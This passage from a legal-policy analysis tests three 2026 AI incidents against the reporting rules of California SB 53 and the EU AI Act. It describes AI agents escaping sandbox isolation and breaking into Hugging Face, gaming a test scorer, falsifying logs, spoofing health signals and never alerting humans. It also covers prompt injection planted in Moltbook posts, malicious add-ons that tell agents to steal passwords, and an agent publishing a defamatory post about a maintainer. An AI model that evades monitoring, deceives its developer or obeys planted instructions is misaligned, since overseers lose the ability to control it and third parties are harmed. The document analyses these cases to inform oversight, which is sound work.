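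Someone could also apply the condition to each part of the campaign separately. After a human approved a break-in, agents worked for long periods without anyone watching each step, and that work might meet the condition by itself. But this reading would cover nearly every use of agents, because people use them to avoid watching each step.

A more basic objection is that a spy's supervision protects nobody. The operators' supervision made this attack worse, since they directed the agents to valuable targets and sorted real results from false ones. It seems odd for a safety law to exclude the attack because of that supervision. Yet the statute refers only to "human" oversight and does not require good intentions. The condition also has a plausible purpose on the ordinary reading, which is to separate crimes a model commits more or less alone from crimes people commit with a model's help.

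If the sceptics are right that the humans did more than Anthropic reported, the case that the agents acted under human oversight is even stronger. A developer that wants to avoid a reporting duty therefore has a reason to emphasise the attackers' role. Anthropic emphasised the agents' role before SB 53 took effect, but the same account written in 2026 would have legal consequences.

### The harm in the GTG-1002 case

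Anthropic reports no deaths or injuries and gives no estimate of the financial damage. If "a handful" means five successful break-ins, they would have had to average more than $200 million in damage each to pass $1 billion. The campaign would fairly easily count as a single incident, because one group ran it with one system and one purpose.

Losses from espionage are hard to value because the victim keeps the original data. A trade secret loses value when a rival obtains it, and SB 53 covers intangible property, so the theft of a chemical process could in principle cause a very large loss. But Anthropic names no victims, and no public source estimates their losses.

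The result is the same under the broad reading of SB 53, which can count smaller harms, because human oversight takes the GTG-1002 campaign outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however severe the damage might have become.

The other three categories are easier to rule out. Nobody took Claude's weights, and nobody was hurt. Claude's invented findings misled the attackers, who were its users, but the deception category covers only deception of the developer. On the public facts, GTG-1002 is therefore not reportable under SB 53. Anthropic's report also does not name the version of Claude involved, so it is not certain that the model passed the computing threshold.

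### The EU duty in September 2025

The European duty took effect about six weeks before Anthropic detected the campaign. The missing version number matters more here, because providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, three days after the duty began. If the attackers used only the May models, Anthropic can argue that it did not yet have to report. It might make the same argument about Opus 4.1, since the Commission treats later versions from the same large training run as one model.

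Leaving the transition period aside, the campaign fits the European definition better than the Californian one. No rule excludes attacks that humans supervise. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards, and the Code of Practice treats such circumvention as something to report on. Anthropic could argue, however, that deliberate misuse is not a malfunction.

The harm is less clear. Anthropic reports no disruption of critical infrastructure. The agents did extract account details and a large amount of private data, which could breach EU data protection law. However, Anthropic says only that the targets were in "multiple countries", and no public source shows that people in the EU were affected.

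It is debatable whether the GTG-1002 campaign is reportable under the EU AI Act. The strongest basis for a report is the Commission's view that serious cybersecurity breaches also count. A successful intrusion at a government agency or a major technology company would very likely be serious. But it qualifies only if that view is read broadly to include breaches of other organizations' systems, because the attackers did not breach Anthropic's own model or computers.

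Anthropic had signed the Code, which sets a five-day limit for initial reports of breaches. If the company knew of a successful break-in when it first detected the campaign, its report would have been due around 20 September, roughly halfway through its ten-day investigation. The Commission had not yet published its reporting form.

No report to the AI Office is on the public record, but the AI Office keeps reports confidential, so this is only weak evidence that none was made. Anthropic says it notified and coordinated with "relevant authorities" but does not name them. They could include the AI Office, but they could equally be American law enforcement or the governments whose agencies the attackers targeted. The Commission has not published a decision on whether the campaign was a serious incident.

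### Too little control and too much

Under California's definition, the attackers' control over the GTG-1002 campaign makes some 30 attacks a single incident, but it also counts as human oversight, which keeps that incident from qualifying. If the attackers had let the agents choose targets and take data without approval, the size of the harm would have been the only remaining obstacle.

Removing the human from Truth Terminal would have made no such difference, because promoting a token would still not be on the list of conduct even if Ayrey had never read or selected any posts. The token's price also depended on thousands of buyers whom neither he nor the bot directed, so the episode has no obvious boundary. It is also unclear whether the event to report would be the endorsement, the boom or the two-year decline.

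## Moltbook and the OpenClaw agents, early 2026

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents write the posts. It opened in late January 2026, and within days thousands of people had connected their agents to it. They ran the agents independently and chose among several companies' models, so Moltbook was a cross-deployer collective with nobody in charge. When it opened, SB 53 had been in effect for four weeks. The EU AI Act's reporting duty also applied, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

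### The software and the network

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. It runs on the owner's computer, where it can manage files, browse the web, execute commands and use messaging apps, according to OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw*. The owner picks the model. The rest of the configuration is in plain text files that set the agent's personality, store its memory and list tasks for it to check periodically without asking its owner, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). Owners can also install add-ons, called skills, from the ClawHub marketplace.

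Suppose a translator in Ghent installs OpenClaw to sort her email and then connects it to Moltbook. Every few hours the agent starts, reads new posts, perhaps writes a comment, and stops. She may not check what it has done for a week.

Moltbook works much like Reddit, with topic-based forums and voting. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that AI had written all of its code.

### How many agents, and whose models

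Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, or 88 agents per person (*Hacking Moltbook*). Nothing stopped one person from registering a million agents with a short script.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 agents that wrote at least one post or comment between 27 January and 6 October 2026, only about 12% of those registered. The number of active agents peaked at around 124,000 a week and then fell by more than 90%. By 8 February, when most of the harms described below had begun, 38,830 accounts had written a post, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). It is unclear how many of the 17,000 owners had an active agent.

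Outsiders mostly cannot tell which models the agents used, because the configuration files stay on the owners' machines, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes. The best available evidence is a keyword search in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026), which covered the posts in which 10,465 agents introduced themselves. In those posts, 1,014 agents mentioned Claude, 82 Gemini, 63 MiniMax, 62 Llama and 35 GPT, and a few mentioned Grok, Qwen or Mistral. Almost 88% mentioned no model.

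These counts are rough, since an agent that only mentioned Claude could be counted as running on it. But they suggest that models from about eight developers took part, and that Anthropic's were the most common among agents that named a model. If any one developer could have seen a large part of Moltbook, it was probably Anthropic.

### How much humans wrote

A Wiz researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) described Moltbook as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But running a bot is different from writing its posts, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used timing to try to distinguish the two.

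Li's method relies on OpenClaw's regular schedule. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take a few minutes, scores close to zero, while an account that posts ten times in one evening and then goes silent for three days scores well above one. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classifies as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classifies as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% were unclear.

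These figures are shares of accounts, and "human-influenced" includes an owner who tells the agent to post now. *Autoreflection* (2026) also objects that irregular timing does not prove a human was involved. An agent may post off schedule because someone mentioned it, because a request failed and it tried again, or because its owner closed the laptop.

Li mainly checks the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which accounts had to log in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, and Li infers that people were running them and noticed the outage. But Li also attributes a rise in regular accounts over the next few days to automated agents returning before the humans did because they needed no manual reconfiguration. These explanations contradict each other, so the 54.8% figure is best treated as a rough indication that human influence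 was common.

### The case that little of this was collective

Stronger evidence for the sceptics is that the agents rarely responded to one another. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that in Moltbook's first three and a half days, 93.5% of comments received no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of viral templates. *Form Without Function* (2026), which covers 40 days, reports that 3.3% of interactions were reciprocated, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms.

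The stories that made Moltbook famous also had doubtful origins. Agents seemed to have founded a religion, claimed to be conscious and published manifestos against humanity. Li traced six such themes and found that none had clearly started with an autonomous agent. Li also found that four accounts had written about a third of all comments, nearly all on 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes the accounts to one person, although their varied wording could mean that more than one was involved. A group like this has a common operator, so part of Moltbook's activity did not come from a collective of agents run by different deployers.

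Some apparent imitation among agents came from the platform. Agents often called their owners "my human", a phrase in the instruction file Moltbook gave them. The file also strongly affected what agents did. *Form Without Function* reports that they ignored advice such as staying on topic until it became an explicit step in a checklist. *Lexical Persistence* found that shifts in how the agents used words did not carry over significantly from one day to the next, whereas on Reddit they did. This suggests that reading one another's posts did not change the agents much.

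De Marzo and colleagues see more collective behaviour. A few posts attracted most of the comments, and interest in a post faded at a predictable rate, as on human networks. However, Holtz points out that such patterns are not specific to human networks. They could arise because agents running on similar models saw the same feed.

Moltbook was therefore structurally a cross-deployer collective, but its agents influenced one another only weakly. The harms must be examined separately to see whether any depended on that influence.

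### The exposed database

On 31 January Wiz researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook's website sends to every visitor. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules on who may read which rows. Moltbook had not set these rules, so anyone could read and change everything. The database held:

- login tokens for all 1.5 million agents, which would have let an attacker post as any of them;
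- about 35,000 email addresses;
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords or keys for other services, including OpenAI keys.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC, and the last vulnerability was closed at 01:00. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the problem independently. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed, but an unknown number of other people could have found the same key.

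The cause was a platform fault, which Moltbook's operator was best placed to discover. Model developers could not have seen how Moltbook had configured its database.

### Malicious add-ons

The first audit of ClawHub covered 2,857 add-ons and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from one campaign, ClawHavoc, according to The Hacker News (2026). Later counts differ widely because the marketplace was growing and the researchers used different methods. *ASTELD* (2026) cites a scan that found at least 824 malicious add-ons among more than 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) gives at least 1,184, which investigators traced to 12 publisher accounts. Stricter checks produce smaller numbers. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 that its researchers confirmed by hand, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 among 98,380 from several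 public registries.

In the main campaign, an add-on showed a fake error message and told the user to paste in a command. The command installed a program that stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. According to *SoK* (2026), 91% of the malicious add-ons also included instructions meant to make the agent carry out the attack itself.

Human attackers caused this harm, and ClawHub made it easy by letting anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish add-ons. ClawHub's operators could have checked the add-ons, and security companies had publicly identified the campaign by early February. None of these sources states how many people lost something or how much they lost.

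### Instructions planted in posts

An agent reading a post may mistake part of the text for a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If someone writes on Moltbook that every agent should reply with its owner's latest email, the translator's agent might do so.

Li cites an analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory that found such instructions in 2.6% of Moltbook content. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) gives a higher figure, 18.4% of posts, but that figure includes any language that encourages action, even harmless advice. Both figures measure what agents could read, not whether they obeyed. The danger is still plausible. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes a case outside Moltbook in which hidden text on a web page made an agent send its user's login details to an attacker.

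The exposed database increased the risk because an attacker could have inserted instructions into a popular post that thousands of agents would read. Wiz edited a live post to confirm that outsiders could change posts.

Of the four problems, only this one requires interaction between agents. Whoever plants the text and the agent that obeys it jointly cause the problem. Moltbook could have scanned posts for commands, and an owner could have checked what the agent did. A model's developer could have noticed a planted command only in text sent to its own model, and only if it kept and reviewed the logs.

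### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request with a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh closed the request after concluding that it came from an AI agent. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

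In the forensic part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh reports that the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. He takes this as good evidence that the agent was running autonomously, but not that its operator was uninvolved in the attack.

The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before it was published. They said their replies to the agent were usually five to ten words long. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none to attack anyone. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without the operator's direction, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human wrote the post. These are one victim's estimates, and the operator's account is unverified.

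In the most likely version, the agent's conduct caused the incident, and an inattentive operator made it worse by keeping the agent running for six days after the attack. The operator had the best chance of noticing the problem. They said they had switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did.

The connection to Moltbook is weak. The operator said the agent had spent time there early on, and Shambaugh thinks the agent may then have rewritten its own personality file under the influence of what it had read. If so, this was a multi-agent episode. Nobody can tell without the earlier versions of the file, so it is safer to classify the episode as a single agent harming one person.

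### Testing the harms against each set of rules

The results in the table are inferences from the legal texts and the public facts.

| Harm | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Developers' own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed database | Not reportable | Not reportable, unless an AI coding tool's error caused it | No clear match |
| Malicious add-ons | Not reportable | Arguable if an agent carried out the theft | OpenAI's disclosure framework, if its model broke a safety constraint |
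| Planted instructions | Not reportable | Not reportable without a victim | The same, if an OpenAI model obeyed |
| Attack on the maintainer | Not reportable | Not reportable | The same, if an OpenAI model wrote the post |

SB 53's categories for stolen weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, and no source reports a death or injury. Nobody took a model's weights. The agent in the Shambaugh case had little supervision, but its operator could still give it instructions, and the damage was to Shambaugh's reputation.

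The deception category doesn't apply either, because SB 53 requires the *model* to use deceptive techniques against its developer. Here, the human operator set up the arrangement that kept each company from seeing all of MJ Rathbun's activity. An operator can therefore defeat a developer's monitoring in this way without creating a critical safety incident.

The add-ons are a harder case for the catastrophic-risk category. An agent that secretly sent its owner's passwords to a thief probably did so without meaningful human oversight. But SB 53 covers conduct that would be theft if a human did it, and a person tricked into handing over passwords is not usually a thief. Calling the agent's conduct a cyberattack would avoid that difficulty. ClawHavoc might also count as a single incident, since investigators traced it to 12 accounts. The amount of damage is the larger obstacle. For losses to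 pass $1 billion, each of the 1,184 add-ons would have had to cost its victims about $845,000 on average. The broad reading accepts smaller losses, but a developer would still need evidence that a loss above the threshold was foreseeable, and the public record contains none.

SB 53's list of crimes does not include defamation. It does include extortion, and Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. However, the agent published its accusations without first threatening him, and accepting a code change would hardly count as handing over property. In any case, damage to one person's reputation would fall far below the threshold.

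The European test gives the same result for Shambaugh, but for different reasons. He does not report serious harm to his health. The third harm in Article 3(49) requires a breach of EU law, which must be large-scale under the draft guidance, and defamation is mostly a matter of national law.

The add-ons come closer to a serious incident. A stolen wallet could be serious harm to property, and stolen passwords could be a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether they qualify depends on whether the user or the agent ran the malicious command. If the user pasted it in, the agent did not malfunction, and the same trick would have worked with ordinary software. If the agent followed the add-on's hidden instructions against its owner's interests, the agent's provider could hardly deny that this was unexpected behaviour. The provider of the underlying model might then have to report it, but only if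 the Commission's view of cybersecurity breaches covers other people's computers.

Whether the case was reportable is arguable, because no public source identifies a victim whose agent carried out the theft, or the model that agent ran on. A company that had signed the Code of Practice had reason to look for this information, since signatories agree to monitor media reports and research, and ClawHavoc was in the news by early February.

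The developers' own criteria would have made little difference at the time. OpenAI's disclosure framework dates from September 2026. Its definition of misalignment would cover an agent that attacked a volunteer against its instructions, however minor the harm, but only if the agent ran on an OpenAI model and OpenAI found out about the attack. Anthropic's August 2026 rules for outside testers do not cover customers' agents. OpenAI's internal response plan may have applied to its customers' leaked keys, but the plan's definitions are not public.

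### Did an AI system leak the data?

The leak of email addresses on Moltbook is the clearest candidate there for a breach of fundamental-rights law. It counts as a serious incident under Article 3(49) only if it probably would not have happened without an incident or malfunction of an AI system.

The Moltbook leak came from a badly configured database, which would have been open however the agents behaved. The same mistake would have exposed the members of a forum for people.

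The private conversations complicate this answer. If an agent sent its owner's OpenAI key to another agent without permission, and the open database then exposed the key to everyone, the agent's misbehavior would be part of the cause of the leak. But Wiz attributes the sharing to users who assumed the messages were private, and a company's access key is not necessarily personal data. *Form Without Function* also documents keys that leaked on Moltbook but does not settle whether owners or agents were to blame.

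A more promising argument concerns the AI that wrote Moltbook's code. Schlicht said he wrote none of it himself. If a coding model left out the access rule, its error indirectly led to the leak, and its provider might have to file a report under Article 55. But Schlicht may never have asked for a secure database, in which case the tool arguably worked as intended. The draft also excludes unexpected user errors, and publishing a site without any security check might be one. Wiz does not name the model, so it is also unclear which company would have to report.

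SB 53 would not cover the coding model in any case, because writing insecure code is not on its list of conduct.

### Who owed a report

On the public facts, nobody was clearly required to file an incident report. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes a reporting duty on Moltbook's operator, who ran a website, on the criminals who published the add-ons, or on the users who owned the agents. The model developers do have reporting duties, but of the four harms, only the add-ons might have triggered them, and only in Europe.

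A developer may have filed a confidential report anyway. Some of the events do appear in records other than developers' reports to AI authorities. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, includes *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* among its reports on Incident 1373, the attack on Shambaugh. *SKILLLITE* reports that in June CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, described another malicious OpenClaw add-on.

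Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Code of Practice acknowledges risks that arise only from interactions between agents but gives no guidance on reducing them or on whether model providers are responsible for them. The claim that it gives no guidance on reducing these risks is slightly overstated, because the Code does suggest ways to identify agents and monitor how they communicate. Their point about responsibility is more convincing. If a planted instruction passed from an agent on one company's model to an agent on another's, the Code would not settle which company should investigate the exchange.

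Shambaugh wants platforms to be able to trace an agent to its operator. Tracing would have helped in his case, because the operator stayed anonymous, and it would give investigators a starting point when no developer has the full record.

### Whether data-protection law filled the gap

Data-protection law fits the exposed database much better than either AI law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires whoever controls personal data to notify a national authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The rule applies whether or not AI was involved, and it covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it. If the GDPR applied to Moltbook and the risk was high enough, the operator had to notify the authority by the evening of 3 February.

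California's breach-notification law could apply too, but it covers an email address only when it leaks with a password or security answer that gives access to an online account. It is unclear whether an agent's login token counts as a password.

Wiz's timeline lists only its messages to Moltbook and the repairs, and mentions no authority. Authorities do not usually publish the notifications they receive, so it is unknown whether Moltbook's operator filed one.

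Even a prompt notification would have covered only the leaked addresses and messages, and a data-protection authority would have had little reason to ask what the agents did afterwards. Suppose an attacker had used the open database to rewrite a popular post so that agents reading it deleted their owners' files. The post might have contained no personal data, and Moltbook's operator might have had no duty to tell any authority that the owners' losses had a common cause.

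## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI ran all of the agents on its own models, so they were a single-developer collective. No human chose the target or approved the attack, unlike in the GTG-1002 campaign. A Cal OES official has said publicly that SB 53 did not require a report, whereas no authority has taken a position on the earlier episodes.

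### A test that pushed agents to cheat

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data, set the scope and could remove confidential details from their report.

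The test used ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. It confined each agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days.

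ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw cannot be used to break in. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that supplies software packages. On the evening of 8 July, one of them used the service to leave a request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there, and about 1,200 eventually joined this improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents apart.

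The agents organised themselves quickly. One sent hundreds of work assignments to others. Agents set up personal mailboxes, adopted rules for vetoing one another's actions, and eventually signed some messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Some gave up their chance of passing to run experiments for the group.

They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But their written reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for it, and much of the board's effort went into fooling that scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

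Wijk and colleagues found that most agents in the attack were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, about 60 had this as their main aim, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The usual explanation, reported in early accounts such as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, was that the models went to Hugging Face for the answers to the test.

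### The break-in and the damage

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July agents became able to read files on a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon they could run their own programs there. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. They reached several private database records and private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

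At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, besides breaching Hugging Face, the agents entered the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and an account on another, unnamed service. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged limited use of four accounts on outside services. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and were still doing so after Hugging Face had shut them out.

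None of these accounts reports an injury or gives a figure for the losses. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One vetoed another's plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the other agent dropped the plan. But such concerns rarely kept agents from attacking Hugging Face. An automated search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

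### Conflicting dates and model counts

The published dates differ mostly because they refer to different events. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack*, traces the break-in's origins to 7 May, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. That date comes from a report of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. In OpenAI's published timeline, the first known note from one agent to others dates from 12 May.

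Hugging Face dates the attack from 9 July, while Wijk and colleagues date it from 11 July. On 9 July the agents were looking for Hugging Face credentials and had taken over the Modal customer's environment, which they later used as a staging ground. The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July. Both dates are reasonable, depending on whether preparation counts as part of the attack.

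OpenAI's date of discovery is also easy to mistake, because agents gained administrator access to the package service twice. OpenAI responded to the first compromise in early July by moving to a fresh copy of the service, then restarted its tests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) dates the discovery of the second compromise to 19 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask it to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same event.

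| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known note for other agents |
| 26 June | Agents first gain administrator access to the package service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–7 July | The service fails; OpenAI investigates, replaces it and restarts tests |
| 9–13 July | Agents prepare and carry out the attack on Hugging Face |
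| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach by unidentified AI agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that the agents were its own |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board at Black Hat |
| 10 August | A Cal OES official testifies in California |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

The number of models is less certain. KQED cites a Bloomberg report that there were three. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but cannot rule out a small contribution from other models. In *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, Underhill (2026) calls the main model IM1, while the investigators use another abbreviation. The two names almost certainly refer to the same model, because both accounts describe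 an internal research model that did most of the work and that OpenAI never planned to release. The evidence therefore best supports a count of two. OpenAI has said that its later flagship, Astra, was not involved.

### What Cal OES told the legislature

On 10 August the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

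Snow's testimony is the strongest authority on SB 53 for any of these episodes because it comes from the office that receives the reports. But it is a remark at a hearing, without published reasons, and it would not bind a court. It is also unclear whether Snow meant the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk or the separate conditions of the deception category.

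SB 53 makes an exception for evaluations in only one of its four categories of reportable incident, deception of the developer, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception. A test that caused an explosion and killed someone could still be reportable as a loss of control. Two news reports describe the law in ways the statute does not support. KQED says it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local says it covers incidents "outside of an evaluation".

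### The first legal analysis

Arnold and Llerena published their analysis in July, soon after OpenAI's first disclosure. They concluded that three of the four categories did not apply because each requires actual harm of a kind or size that had not occurred. They thought the deception category might apply but considered every point uncertain.

They are clearly right about the categories for stolen weights and loss of control, which both require death or bodily injury. Their conclusion about the catastrophic-risk category holds on the narrow reading but may not hold on the broad one, under which smaller harm counts if a disaster above the threshold was foreseeable.

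The attack fits the rest of that category better than any earlier episode because it was a cyberattack that no human supervised. OpenAI's on-call staff had looked at suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks earlier, but nobody at the company knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The attack is also easy to describe as a single incident because the agents shared one message board and one purpose.

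It is harder to judge whether a loss of more than $1 billion was foreseeable. Many companies download models and software from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered popular files could in principle harm many of them. One agent recognised that a stolen key would let it delete machines that Hugging Face was using, but did not delete them. Nobody has published an estimate of what a worse version of the attack would have cost. The incident therefore arguably falls into this category on the broad reading, but plainly does not on the narrow one.

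### The deception category after the August findings

Arnold and Llerena wrote that public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Cal OES testified five days after OpenAI first described the message board and 16 days before the investigators published their findings on falsified logs. Those findings affect most of the category's conditions.

The first condition, that a frontier model used "deceptive techniques", is probably met. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain results that agents had falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents had found a way to make the log show one command while the computer ran another. They were testing the method for later use in a faked solution, and their false entries ended up in OpenAI's real records. OpenAI could still argue that every falsification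 the investigators found was a small and obvious test, and that an entry reading "SPOOFTEST" was not meant to fool anyone.

The deception must also be "against the frontier developer". The findings help OpenAI somewhat. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about changing their transcripts aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. Signs of agents trying to hide from humans were rare and weak, and the clearest involved Hugging Face's staff, as when one agent described malicious code as a temporary diagnostic.

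Still, the test was OpenAI's, and the company would have relied on its results, so a faked pass would have misled it about what its model could do. Deceiving a company's software in order to mislead the company about its own product is most naturally described as deceiving the company. The transcript check was imaginary, which makes the case stranger. But SB 53 requires that a model use deceptive techniques to subvert controls or monitoring, and this wording does not clearly require the model to succeed.

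A scorer that only marks answers probably does not count as "controls or monitoring", but the agents expected one that reads transcripts for rule-breaking, which looks much more like monitoring. There is also evidence that does not depend on the scorer. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, including by faking signals that OpenAI's infrastructure uses to confirm that a machine is working normally. The agents mostly did this to remove whatever was blocking their next step, but the statute does not require a long-term plan.

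The exception for evaluations is the easiest condition to resolve. Arnold and Llerena noted that ExploitGym measures hacking skill and was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. OpenAI also could not convincingly claim that it had designed the test to elicit falsified logs, because the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and the impossible exercises that drove them to cheat were a mistake.

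The remaining condition is "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest to satisfy. They argued that greater hacking ability makes the possible consequences of agents' actions more serious, but that most improvements in AI models do too. Because the event caused little monetary harm and no injuries, they considered it far from a disaster of the size the law describes.

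The August findings weaken this argument because they concern what the agents were inclined to do as well as how skilled they were. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds, kept it up for days and told no human. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the event was as much a failure of alignment as of security. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot".

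But under the statute, the model must have deceived its developer "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. If only the falsified logs count, the evidence of that risk is modest, because the investigators saw only small tests. If the deception is judged together with the attack it was part of, the condition is probably met. The second reading seems more sensible, because a forged log is dangerous mainly for what it conceals, but it is less literal. No court has chosen between the two.

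OpenAI could also argue that the risk from its public products may have risen much less, because it had switched off its hacking filters for the test. The investigators think those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a developer's own development and use of a model. OpenAI could also dispute whether the research model passed the computing threshold, although a model this capable very likely did.

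The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them or that more skilful falsification had escaped notice. Either possibility would mean there was more deception than reported.

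The facts known since 26 August make the case for the deception category much stronger than it was in July, though still only arguable. The remaining doubt is mostly about the risk condition.

### Whether Cal OES reconsidered

Cal OES has given no public sign that it changed its view after the August findings. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true but does not explain why this incident falls outside the law. It also treats the event as a security breach, whereas the category most likely to apply concerns deception. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September, still gives the officials' view as it stood at the hearing.

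Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has not publicly contradicted Cal OES. He told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident, which suggests he has some doubt that SB 53 does. Courts give little weight to what a legislator says about a law after it has passed.

The new facts could also have started a new reporting period. If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August, before the hearing. But the company may not have known about the falsified logs at that point. It had certainly learned of them by 26 August, when the investigators published their findings, so OpenAI's report on them was due by 10 September at the latest. Any report would be confidential. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name Cal OES.

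The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack. Only he can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and the penalty section does not require Cal OES to agree that a report was due. The investigation does not mean he thinks OpenAI broke the reporting rule. He could also examine whether OpenAI followed its published safety framework or kept to the agreement with his office that accompanied its change to a for-profit company.

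At the hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The Hugging Face case does not settle that, because if Cal OES is right, OpenAI complied without doing anything.

### The case for a report in Europe

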